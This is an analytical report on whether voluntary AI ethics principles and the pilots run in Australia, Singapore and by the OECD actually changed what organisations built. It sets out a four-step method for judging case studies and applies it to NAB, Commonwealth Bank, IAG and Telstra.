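# Do voluntary AI principles change decisions? What the pilot programs in Australia and Singapore, the OECD's pilot and company reports show

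## The principles, the pilots and the company reports

Voluntary AI principles are short, general commitments, such as "fairness" or "accountability", that an organisation makes about its AI systems. Nobody has to adopt them, and they carry no penalties of their own. They often overlap with laws that do carry penalties. For example, a lender that discriminates unlawfully can be penalised whether or not it has committed to fairness.

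Between 2019 and 2023, Australia, Singapore, the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body) and the G7 group of large advanced economies each wrote voluntary AI principles or a voluntary code. A principle can be stated in one sentence, but a team that has to choose training data or decide who reviews a rejected application needs more detail. Governments and the OECD therefore began to run pilots, time-limited trials in which volunteers apply a framework and report back to the body that wrote it.

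The Australian Government's release *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* named five companies that had volunteered for its trial: the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecoms company Telstra, Microsoft, and the software firm Flamingo AI. The companies were to ensure that the principles "deliver practical benefits and translate into real world solutions". A later Australian trial, with government agencies, had a narrower aim. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, it offered agencies a consistent way to check a project against the principles, because they faced complex decisions about AI without established expertise or time-tested frameworks. The OECD wanted to refine a draft questionnaire and see how well it worked, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*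 (2024).

The agency trial and the OECD trial mainly tested a form. Only the company trial had a stated aim close to finding out whether principles change what gets built, and that aim was loosely worded.

Agreeing with AI principles may not by itself lead to action. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. The survey came after most of the pilots and relies on self-reports.

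### What the frameworks contain

The Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) has eight entries:

- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values, meaning respect for people's rights, diversity and autonomy
- fairness, which takes in accessibility as well as discrimination
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety, meaning that a system does what its makers intended without unreasonable risk
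- transparency and explainability
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a system's use or its outcomes
- accountability

Australia's AI principles differ a good deal in how much they could constrain anyone. The wellbeing principle requires that AI systems "should benefit individuals, society and the environment", and few companies think their own product fails that test. An outsider can at least roughly check contestability, because a process for challenging a decision either exists or doesn't. But contestability applies only where a system "significantly impacts" someone, and the government left that threshold to depend on context.

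Singapore's counterpart is longer and more practical. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) comes from the Personal Data Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, and rests on two guiding principles. Decision-making with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI solutions should be human-centric. The commission concedes straight away that nobody can attain perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and asks organisations to get as close as possible. Most of the document then concerns practice, in four areas:

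- internal governance, or who in the organisation answers for the system
- the level of human involvement in decisions
- operations management, which includes the choice of data and the upkeep of models
- communication with customers and other stakeholders

Two passages in the framework bear on whether such a document can change a decision. The PDPC addresses its recommendations to organisations that "have decided to deploy AI technologies at scale". Those organisations have mostly made the largest decision already, which is whether to use AI at all, although the commission adds that an organisation should consider a solution without AI if deploying AI ethically would cost more than the expected benefit. The PDPC also recommends that any departure from a company's own values be a conscious decision with a documented rationale. If companies published these rationales, they would be excellent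 evidence of whether principles affect decisions.

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Five state values: inclusive growth and wellbeing; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five more are recommendations to policymakers, such as investing in AI research and preparing for changes in the labour market. The 47 adherents are public authorities, not companies, so the list of adherents doesn't show what any firm does.

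The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on the OECD principles and dates from Japan's presidency of the group in 2023. It lists 11 voluntary actions for developers of the most advanced systems, including testing for risks before and after release, reporting incidents, securing the model against theft, and labelling AI-generated content where technically feasible. Unusually for this literature, the code also allows for the possibility that a system is never released. It says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that, among other things, undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights.

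In the same text, the G7 promised monitoring tools to help organisations "stay accountable". The result is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a standard set of questions based on the 11 actions. Organisations that volunteer describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes their answers.

### Use cases, assessments, reports and loops

A use case is one particular application of AI by one organisation, such as a bank's use of facial recognition to check that the person opening an account is the person on the driving licence. The distinction between a technology and a use case matters because the same software can be harmless in one setting and discriminatory in another, and because decisions to stop or alter something nearly always concern a use case.

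An impact assessment is a structured form in which a team records the risks of a use case and what it will do about them. For example, a government agency might want software to sort incoming letters by topic. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, the current form for Australian federal agencies, an assessing officer first completes four sections, which include rating the risks before any safeguards. If every rating is low, an approving officer can end the assessment there and the project goes ahead, with plans for monitoring. If any rating is medium or high, the team goes on to eight further sections about specific harms, the people affected and extra controls. If the agency later changes the software's scope materially, such as by letting it answer the letters as well, it has to revalidate the assessment.

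A responsible-AI report is a company's own periodic account of how it governs its AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a typical example, covers how the company develops, releases and operates AI, how it uses AI internally, and what it contributes to research and standards. Microsoft says the report is meant to share what it has learned and where challenges remain. It has published one each year since May 2024. The company chooses the examples, so a lack of bad outcomes among them would not show that none occurred.

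Then there is the question of what people do once a system is running. The PDPC distinguishes three levels of human involvement:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person makes every final decision and the AI only advises. A doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses, then decides on the diagnosis and the treatment.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** a person supervises and steps in when needed. A navigation system plans the route, and the driver adjusts it when the road ahead is congested.
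- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts with no human oversight of individual decisions. An online shop recommends products automatically.

The commission suggests choosing a level by weighing the probability of harm against its severity. A poor food recommendation does little harm because the customer can decline to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the decision. Feasibility also matters, because no person could approve each order in high-speed financial trading. The levels are useful to outsiders because a move from one to another is a concrete design change that a case study can describe in a line.

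### The pilots in order

Some of the best-known material comes from outside the pilots. In January 2020 Singapore released a Compendium of Use Cases alongside the second edition of its framework. *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), a release from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the featured organisations as having "implemented or aligned" their practices with the framework, and reports that more than fifteen organisations had adopted it or aligned with it. The word "aligned" calls for some caution, because a company whose practices already matched the framework would qualify without having changed anything.

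Singapore then moved towards testing. The OECD's *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* describes a voluntary toolkit, announced in May 2022, for checking an AI system's performance against its developer's claims and internationally accepted ethics principles. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA later launched a pilot on the technical testing of generative AI applications, which produce text or images. The Australian government published a case study from the company trial in July 2021, and iTnews' *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification* reported on it the following week. The OECD ran a second pilot before it revised its questionnaire, as it noted when it launched the new version (OECD, 2026).

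| When | Who ran it | Who took part | What they tried out or published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to July 2021 | Australian Government | Five companies at the launch | The eight principles | Australian Government; iTnews |
| January 2020 | IMDA | Local and international organisations | Compendium of Use Cases (published examples, not a pilot) | IMDA |
| From May 2022 | Singapore's government | Companies that opt in | AI Verify testing toolkit | OECD |
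| 9 July to 6 September 2024 | OECD | 20 organisations from 10 countries | Draft reporting framework for the Hiroshima code | UK government |
| September to November 2024 | Digital Transformation Agency | 21 federal agencies | Draft impact assessment with 11 sections | Digital Transformation Agency |
| From February 2025 | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA | Volunteers in several countries | Technical tests of generative AI applications | AI Verify Foundation |
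| Before May 2026 | OECD | Organisations from seven countries | Version 2.0 of the reporting framework | OECD |

### Where each framework stands now

The Australian Government now describes its eight AI principles in the past tense, as having "guided businesses and governments", and points readers to the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (21 October 2025). The guidance condenses the ten "guardrails" of a 2024 voluntary safety standard into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The centre says these practices remain aligned with the eight principles, though fairness no longer has its own heading.

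Federal agencies still use the old principles, because the impact assessment measures each use case against them. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced that these assessments would become mandatory under a policy in effect from 15 December 2025. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement for the use cases the policy covers. This complicates the evidence, because an agency that redesigns a project after a compulsory assessment is following a government rule, even if that rule is based on a voluntary principle.

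Singapore has kept its original framework and added one for generative AI. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the 2020 edition as the voluntary guide for traditional AI, which makes predictions from historical data. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions, including incident reporting, security and content provenance. It includes the older practices in its dimension on trusted development and deployment.

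Singapore launched a framework in January 2026 for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf, such as making a payment. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) lists its four dimensions: limiting an agent's powers in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. The ministry had invited case studies showing how organisations can deploy agentic AI responsibly, so a company that built an agent and abandoned it because it disliked the results had no obvious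 reason to submit one.

The OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and is meant to make reporting easier for small firms. By then, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and the OECD's list includes Amazon, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 feed into the next analytical review.

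### A bank and a face-matching tool

NAB, one of the Australian volunteers, tested a service from the Sydney company OCR Labs. According to iTnews, the service captures images of a customer's identity document and matches them with photos and video it takes of the customer, so that the customer can open an account without visiting a branch. Under the fairness principle, which clearly applies to such a tool, the Australian Government asked for systems that everyone can use and that do not lead to "unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups".

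Suppose a bank finds that its face-matching tool fails more often for older customers or people with darker skin. It could drop the tool, offer it only for low-value accounts, delay the launch until the error rates are closer together, or have an employee review every failed match. It could also write a page about its commitment to fairness and launch the tool as planned. Whichever it chose, the bank might sincerely report that it had applied the fairness principle, and it would have been under pressure from anti-discrimination law anyway. Its report would therefore not show what it did differently because of the principle.

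## How to judge whether a principle changed a decision

To find out whether a principle made a difference, a reader of a case study or company report can take four steps:

1. Find out what the organisation planned before anyone applied the principle.
2. Place the outcome on a five-point scale: stopped, restricted, altered, procedure added, or described only.
3. Rule out other causes, such as law, cost, poor accuracy and bad publicity.
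4. Ask whether the change cost the organisation anything.

Comparing the plan with the outcome shows whether a decision changed, but it is harder to show that the principle caused the change. Controlled experiments would make this easier, but they are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. For now, most of the work is closer to detecting changes than to showing what caused them.

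### Step 1: find the earlier plan

A decision changed if what an organisation built or deployed differs from what it had planned. Suppose a lender buys software to decide on loan applications, and its case study reports that an employee reviews every rejection. The review is a change if the lender had planned to let the software reject people automatically, but not if it had always meant to keep its reviewers, because then the principle only relabelled an existing practice.

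The best evidence of a plan is a document written before anyone applied the principle, such as a business case, a tender or an early design. A recollection written for publication is weaker because the writer already knows how the project ended and which framework the case study is supposed to illustrate. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from evidence within a single case, Collier (2011) says that researchers need careful descriptions of specific moments before they can explain how one led to the next.

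Often nobody has recorded what an organisation planned to do before it applied a principle. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, surveyed practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the practitioners' view, should have abandoned. Most described no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead. Where no earlier plan survives, a reader should record the change as unknown rather than record that nothing changed.

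### Step 2: place the outcome on the scale

The categories "stopped", "restricted" and "altered" count as changed decisions. The other two cover organisations that added a form or committee and organisations that only described what they were already doing. The examples below all concern the imaginary lender.

| Outcome | Clear example | Borderline case | Where the borderline case belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
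| Stopped | The lender cancels the software and keeps its old process | It cancels the project, then buys similar software a year later | Delayed, so not stopped; score the software it eventually uses |
| Restricted | It uses the software only for small loans | It starts with small loans, as planned, and extends the software to all loans six months later | Described only, because a planned phase is not a restriction |
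| Altered | It removes applicants' postcodes from the data | It drops one feature and sells the rest unchanged | Altered, even if the announcement calls the feature "discontinued" |
| Procedure added | A committee must sign off every new model | An employee now reviews each rejection | Altered if the employee really makes the decision; procedure added if the employee only signs a form |
| Described only | It publishes a page on how the software meets the fairness principle | It reports that it "retained" human review | Described only, unless an earlier plan had removed the review |

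Many disagreements about scoring disappear once the reader has defined the use case. Chappidi and Singh mention HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants. This counts as a stop if the use case is facial analysis, but as an alteration if it is screening applicants. They also cite Uber, which suspended its vehicles in Tempe but continued in Pittsburgh. This counts as a restriction if the use case is the whole programme.

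An organisation's announcement that it has abandoned an AI system needs checking against what happened later. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents for responses containing words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52 because the incident didn't involve an AI system or because the organisation hadn't really abandoned the system. Some organisations had only updated it or had brought it back.

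The scale measures how far a decision moved from the plan, not how much good the change did. Removing one harmful feature from a system with a million users could help far more people than cancelling a small trial.

### Why a new procedure may change nothing

Creating an ethics committee is weaker evidence that a principle changed a decision than removing postcode data is, because an organisation's formal policy and its daily work can drift apart, which sociologists call decoupling.

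Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and policies because the people around them expect it. Meeting these expectations makes an organisation look proper and modern, which helps it attract support and resources whether or not the work improves. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them closely would get in the way. The organisation therefore keeps the formal structure because it is expected, and lets staff work out informally how to get things done.

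Meyer and Rowan described several ways organisations keep their formal structure separate from their actual work. Organisations make goals vague, turn inspection into a ceremony, and avoid collecting data on results. Examples include hospitals that "treat, not cure" patients and ignore information on cure rates. An AI ethics committee would fit the pattern if it counted the projects it reviewed but not those it changed.

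This is a theory that long predates AI principles, so it gives readers something to check for but doesn't show that any particular committee is useless. A gap between policy and practice doesn't prove bad faith either. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some of the gaps were intentional, and others were unplanned.

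Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, applies a similar idea to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that formal oversight exists but has little effect on decisions, because competition shortens deadlines and weakens reviewers' authority. The paper relies on public documents, which are poor evidence of how much authority reviewers have inside a company.

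An organisation can also follow its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012) discuss this second kind of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. For example, a team might fully complete a fairness assessment and still release an unfair system. So a new procedure is evidence of a changed decision only when a reader can identify a project that came out differently because of it.

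### Step 3: rule out other causes

Suppose the lender did cancel its software. It may have had a fairness principle, a warning from its lawyers, a supplier that had doubled its prices and a critical newspaper article, all in the same month. A few questions help to separate them:

- Did the change go beyond what the law required? If the lender made it only in countries where the law demanded it, the law is the better explanation.
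- Did the project still have its budget and a reasonable prospect of profit?
- Did the software meet its own accuracy targets? A tool that works badly for everyone would probably have failed without any principle. The fairness principle is a better explanation if the tool met its overall target and the lender held it back because of a gap between groups.
- Did the lender decide before the first public criticism, or after it?

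How common these other causes look depends heavily on where researchers search. Chappidi and Singh sorted reasons for abandoning AI into six categories: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development difficulties, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases from the incident database, but to three of the 17 cases from their survey of practitioners. Among those 17 cases, development difficulties contributed to 14 and limited resources to nine.

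Neither set gives the true proportion. The incident database collects public controversies, so ethical complaints are bound to be common in it, and the survey had only 28 usable responses. Even the 81 cases provide little evidence about the effect of voluntary principles. About half of the 91 also involved outside pressure, such as a backlash on social media or criticism from civil rights groups, and about four in ten involved legal concerns. An organisation that withdraws a system because the public finds it unethical may be protecting its reputation.

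An organisation's public explanation for a decision can understate or overstate the role of its principles. Stanford withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had linked to misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 cases, the responsible organisation had abandoned the algorithm. They relied on public material and suspected that it left out some motives, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. A company could also credit its principles for ending a project that was losing money.

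Causes can also work together. For example, the fairness principle might lead a team to test its software early, and the test might uncover a breach of discrimination law. It then helps to ask what the organisation would have done without the principle. If a regulator would have forced the same change a year later, the principle brought the change forward by a year, which can matter a great deal to the people whose loans the software would have refused.

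### Step 4: ask what the change cost

An organisation that gives up revenue, delays a launch or writes off money provides stronger evidence that a principle changed its decision than one that publishes a statement. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI. Managers could take some actions on their own, such as reviewing their team's work or protecting private data, but they needed the organisation's backing for expensive ones, such as audits or delaying a product.

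In the survey, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where respondents reported committed leaders and organisational principles. But an organisation that already cares about responsible AI may be more likely both to write principles and to carry out the practices, and a survey of this kind can't easily distinguish that from an effect of the principles themselves.

It matters whether a principle made an organisation give something up, because organisations have been accused of "ethics washing", which means adopting the language and structures of ethics for the sake of their reputation, or to keep regulators away, without changing much of what they do. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to law. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to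 ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported a similar accusation from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had helped to write the European Union's AI ethics guidelines. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called those guidelines vague and short-sighted, but also the best in the world on the subject.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, charges that ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Readers can rarely observe an organisation's motives, but they can sometimes see whether a constraint made it give anything up. An organisation interested only in its reputation would seldom cancel a profitable project, though it might sacrifice a small one for good publicity. The relevant measure is therefore what the organisation gave up minus what it gained.

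Low cost doesn't show that a change was fake. It makes the cause harder to identify, because an organisation could make a cheap change for almost any reason. A phone line for challenging a loan decision is cheap, but it could matter a great deal to someone whom the software wrongly rejected. Smith and colleagues point out that ethics washing lies in the gap between policy and practice, and that no practice is ethics washing in itself. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also warns against dismissing ethics as nothing but a façade.

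### How much each piece of evidence should count

Process tracing, the method that Collier describes, includes hoop tests and smoking-gun tests. A claim that fails a hoop test is rejected, but passing only shows that the claim is still possible. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a claim, while failing one weakens it only slightly.

Collier illustrates both tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curry. A suspect from outside had a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test, but many innocent people would pass it too. Only someone in the horse trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night, which is close to smoking-gun evidence that someone in the household was involved.

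Timing is a good hoop test for whether an AI principle changed a decision. If a lender redesigned its software in March and first saw a fairness principle in June, the principle didn't cause the redesign. A redesign in September passes the test, but the lender could still have made it for another reason. A smoking gun would be a dated internal record showing that the lender cancelled a profitable project and gave the principle as its reason.

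A simple calculation can compare how strongly each kind of evidence suggests that principles bind, meaning that they sometimes change what an organisation builds. The percentages here are illustrative, not measured. A reader starts by thinking it equally likely that principles bind and that they only label what the organisation would have built anyway. If the chance of seeing a retained human check is 80% when principles bind and 60% when they don't, then seeing one raises the probability that they bind from 50% to 80 / (80 + 60), or 57%.

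| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Chance of seeing it if principles bind | Chance if they only label | Even odds move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case study reports a retained human check | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| A dated record shows a profitable project cancelled on a named principle | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| A collection open only to deployed systems contains no stopped projects | 100% | 100% | 50% |

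A retained human check is weak evidence that principles bind, because it is common whether or not they do. A cancellation record is rare either way but ten times more likely if principles bind. About eight independent reports of a retained human check would provide as much evidence as one cancellation record, but eight case studies that followed the same template wouldn't be independent.

The last row describes selection on deployment, which means publishing only cases that went live. In the same Holmes story, a dog's silence in the night was a clue because guard dogs usually bark at strangers, so the visitor was probably someone it knew. A collection that accepts only deployed systems would contain no stopped projects even if principles had stopped many, so their absence, unlike the dog's silence, is not evidence.

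A lack of cancellation records is much stronger evidence that principles don't bind if the collection would accept stopped projects. Suppose twenty organisations submit cases, each free to include a cancellation record, and none does. With the chances in the table, and assuming that the organisations are independent and that principles bind in all of them or in none, a 50% probability that principles bind falls to about 13%. The submission rules can therefore matter more than the number of cases, so they are worth checking first. Accepting stopped projects wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because people also prefer to talk about projects that went ahead. Chappidi and Singh specifically asked for abandoned projects and still received 12, compared with 23 that respondents thought suitable to continue.

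### Principles that leave no visible stop

A defender of AI principles can object that this is the wrong evidence to look for. Principles may work mainly by deterring people from proposing bad projects, or by changing how engineers work from the start. A company whose staff had absorbed a fairness principle would have few unfair projects to cancel.

The objection has some support. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Kim and Saxena (2025) ran three design experiments on sorting ideas for AI products by risk and benefit. Participants were receptive to raising ethical concerns early and identified low-risk, high-benefit ideas. An idea rejected at this stage never becomes a project that someone has to stop. Chappidi and Singh cite earlier research in which record-keeping requirements, including legal ones, dissuaded practitioners from building some systems, and they note that unbuilt systems leave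 little documentation. Even Meyer and Rowan accepted that ceremony can bind people to act in good faith, so a principle adopted for show might slowly change how staff behave.

The absence of cancellation records is also weaker evidence if principles bind mostly by deterring proposals. If the chance of a record from each organisation were 2% instead of 10%, finding none from the twenty organisations would lower a 50% probability that principles bind only to about 45%.

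But if principles deter proposals, there should be other evidence of this. Collier describes a test for "auxiliary outcomes", side effects that a cause should produce outside the main chain of events. In his example, Sherlock Holmes finds lame sheep near the stable and infers that the trainer had practised on them before trying to injure the racehorse. If a fairness principle deters proposals, staff should make fewer of the kind it discourages after the organisation adopts it, with no similar fall in other proposals. The fall should come sooner in departments that adopted the principle sooner. Notes from early meetings should include some rejected ideas with reasons, and staff should be able to name a few.

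Changed habits would show up in first drafts. Engineers who had absorbed the principle would test for gaps between groups before any reviewer asked, and their early designs would already include a way to appeal. Reviewers would then find less to correct, but the same would happen if staff had merely learned which phrases get a proposal approved, so a reader would need to compare the systems as well as the forms.

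## Australia's trial with companies, 2019–2021

The Australian Government announced its company trial with five volunteers, but Commonwealth Bank (2021) later described itself as one of six. The sixth appears to be the insurer IAG, which says it took part in 2020–21. *Predictive Total Loss*, by three IAG staff (Dolman, Sakai and You, 2021), describes in detail the system IAG tested.

### Who chose the systems and wrote the case studies

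The companies that volunteered for the trial seem to have chosen their own systems, and the record consists largely of their descriptions of those systems. Commonwealth Bank was already developing an app feature called Bill Sense, and its chief decision scientist, Dan Jermyn, considered it a great case study of responsible AI at scale, according to ZDNet's *CBA turns focus on applying responsible AI following national ethics framework pilot*. Telstra tested the principles on two AI systems and prepared its own case study, according to IBRS's *Case Studies in AI Ethics*. The Australian Government published company case studies and some general findings in July 2021, and now directs readers to the National Library's Trove archive for them.

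Sources describe the trial's purpose differently. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes the case studies as a way to evaluate how useful and effective the principles were. *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), a report by the Australian think tank CEDA, says the aim was to collect practical lessons and understand the difficulties of implementation. CEDA's description fits the published material better, because the companies explained how they applied the principles but not what they would have built without them.

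Most of the general findings concern how to organise the work. According to Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021), companies that bought AI recognised that they couldn't outsource responsibility for it, and companies that sold AI found it hard to manage what customers did with it. Participants also found fairness hard to judge and measure. One finding, though, is that the buyer and developer should consider redesigning a system that doesn't suit the buyer's purpose. Neither summary of the findings gives an example of a company that did so.

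Little is known about two of the volunteers, Microsoft and Flamingo AI. ZDNet's *Australia's digital minister avoiding legislating AI ethics and will remain voluntary framework* reports that Microsoft's Australian corporate affairs director described an internal governance structure with rules and training, but it mentions no particular system. It also names Flamingo AI as a volunteer but doesn't describe anything the company tested.

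### NAB: checking customers' faces

NAB finished its trial of OCR Labs' face-matching service in December 2020, after the pandemic had greatly increased its need for new ways to check identities. The main design choice that iTnews reports from the case study was to pass a request to a banker, instead of rejecting it, when the software couldn't verify the customer. A customer whom the software recognises poorly would therefore get a second chance, which fits the fairness principle well. The banker offers less protection when the software accepts an impostor, although NAB monitored every request during the trial.

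According to the case study, NAB "intentionally chose not to completely automate" the tool. The bank had evidently considered full automation but may never have planned it. Without a record of an earlier design, we can't tell whether sending failed matches to a banker was a change.

Reasons other than the government's principles could also explain the banker's role. NAB's *Data Ethics Principles* commit the bank to keeping humans able to oversee decisions that AI helps to make, though the document is undated and may or may not predate the trial. NAB also had a commercial reason, because it loses a customer whenever the software turns away a genuine applicant.

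Westpac could have provided a rough comparison, because it tried the same technology under its St. George brand but was not among the government's volunteers. If Westpac also sent failed matches to its staff, the trial probably had little to do with NAB's choice. If Westpac rejected those customers automatically, the case that the principles influenced NAB would be somewhat stronger, though the two banks could have differed for other reasons.

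NAB's clearest changes were to its procedures. It merged some of its data and AI ethics processes, raised awareness among staff, prepared to monitor the tool after launch, and gave employees ways to seek advice about ethical risks. These changes count as "procedure added" on the outcome scale.

### Commonwealth Bank: predicting bills

Bill Sense predicts a customer's regular payments up to 12 months ahead, so the customer can see how much money to set aside each month. It uses 20 machine-learning models and processes 16 billion transactions. Jermyn told ZDNet that the bank examined the feature against each of the eight principles, from the first ideas to customer feedback.

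Jermyn also said that the principles "sat really neatly" with the bank's existing controls, and that privacy and transparency had been central to its work since long before AI. That may well be true, but if the existing controls already covered the same ground, Bill Sense would probably have turned out much the same without the trial. Jermyn did suggest that the principles could help by drawing attention to matters, such as fairness, that developers of complex systems can overlook. But Jermyn gave no example of something the bank had overlooked, which would have been good evidence of this.

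The bank also gives fairly little detail about fairness. Finextra's *CBA puts AI ethics at centre of Bill Sense* reports that the feature uses information in the same way for every customer, which the bank says makes bias less likely. But a model can treat everyone's data identically and still predict badly for people with irregular bills. The bank has an internal service that checks its models for such disparities, and the results for Bill Sense would be more informative than this general assurance.

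None of the principles seems to have conflicted with a commercial aim. Both customers and the bank have obvious reasons to want a feature that warns customers about bills. Bill Sense does not share information with billers or obtain any from them. This might have meant giving up income if the bank had planned to sell such data, but there is no sign that it had.

Commonwealth Bank also runs a "customer engagement engine", which uses 400 models to personalise how the bank communicates with customers. This system would have been a harder test than Bill Sense, because it could create a much more direct conflict between the customer's wellbeing and the bank's sales than a bill reminder could. Bill Sense itself rates "described only" on the scale.

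### IAG: warning customers about written-off cars

A total loss is a car that an insurer decides to write off instead of repairing. At IAG, these claims took about 15 days on average, and customers spent much of that time not knowing whether they would need another car. IAG trained a model on past claims to predict a total loss from what the customer reports at the start, including a written description of the accident. If the model's score is high enough, the customer gets a text message with a link to information about what happens when a car is written off.

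The model only triggers the message and makes no decisions about claims. Dolman and colleagues call this a critical design decision and discuss it under the principle of human-centred values. But earlier in the paper they give another reason for it, that the model isn't accurate enough to settle a claim by itself. An insurer with no ethics principles would have had the same reason to keep the model from making final decisions.

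IAG also had to choose the confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, needed to trigger a message. The team set it at 0.85, at which about 90% of the warnings were correct. A lower threshold would have warned more people whose cars were beyond repair, but also more people whose cars weren't. The team judged false alarms to be the greater harm and presents the high threshold as its response to the fairness principle. At 90% accuracy, roughly 500 of the first 5,000 recipients would still have received a false alarm. IAG reported no significant complaints about them.

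This threshold is the trial's most likely example of a design change that cost a company money. IAG expected better-informed customers to contact it less often, which would save money, so each message it held back slightly reduced that saving. But IAG also had a business reason to avoid false alarms, and it put the project through its own ethics process, which might well have raised the same concern. The threshold would count as "altered" if IAG had first planned a lower one, but the paper mentions no such plan, so the change is unknown.

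IAG came closest to a real conflict over transparency. The team prioritised accuracy over making the model explainable, which it thought unnecessary because the messages didn't significantly affect customers. It gave contestability little attention for the same reason, and noted that customers could already use the insurer's complaints process. This is mostly reasonable for a text message, but under the Australian Government's explanation of the transparency principle, people should be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system, however little it affects them. IAG chose not to tell all its customers about the system in advance, though it says anyone could query a message. The team therefore decided that a principle applied only weakly where following it would have been inconvenient.

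The insurer tested the messages by comparing customers who received them with a randomly chosen control group. In a sample of 200, it found a gain of about 10 points in net promoter score, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend a company. This is decent evidence that the messages improved customers' experience, but the experiment didn't test the effect of the principles. That would have required comparing projects that used them with projects that didn't.

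### Telstra: rules for buying AI

Telstra reported more new procedures than any other participant. According to iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use*, the trial helped the company write down minimum standards for its AI suppliers. Telstra would ask them how they built a system, what data they trained it on, and whether they regularly checked it for bias. It turned the standards into a policy covering purchased and in-house AI, began reviewing how it supervised suppliers, and set up training for the staff involved. The trial also helped it identify one person accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell a supplier's system.

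Telstra links these changes to the trial more directly than the banks do. The changes still belong under "procedure added", because iTnews does not report that Telstra rejected any supplier or changed any product. A list of questions can matter much more if a bad answer loses the supplier a contract than if the supplier only has to return a completed form.

It is also unclear how much of this the trial started. iTnews reports that Telstra extended the remit of its existing Risk Council for AI and Data to cover uses of AI. But the *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024), from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, says that in 2019 Telstra introduced a register of its AI use cases and council review of the high-impact ones. The government didn't announce the trial until November 2019. If the register and reviews came earlier that year, the trial can't have caused them,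 though it may have improved them.

The institute adds that Telstra helped the government develop the eight principles. The principles may therefore partly reflect what companies like Telstra already did or were willing to do.

### Telstra's reviews since the trial

Telstra's later process covers the whole company, so it is a better place than the trial to look for stopped projects. As of April 2024, employees had to submit high-impact use cases to the risk council, which met every fortnight. The council could approve a use case, recommend ways to reduce its risks, or escalate it to a group of executives if members couldn't agree or thought the risk was high. The Human Technology Institute doesn't list refusal among the council's options, although the executives could presumably refuse.

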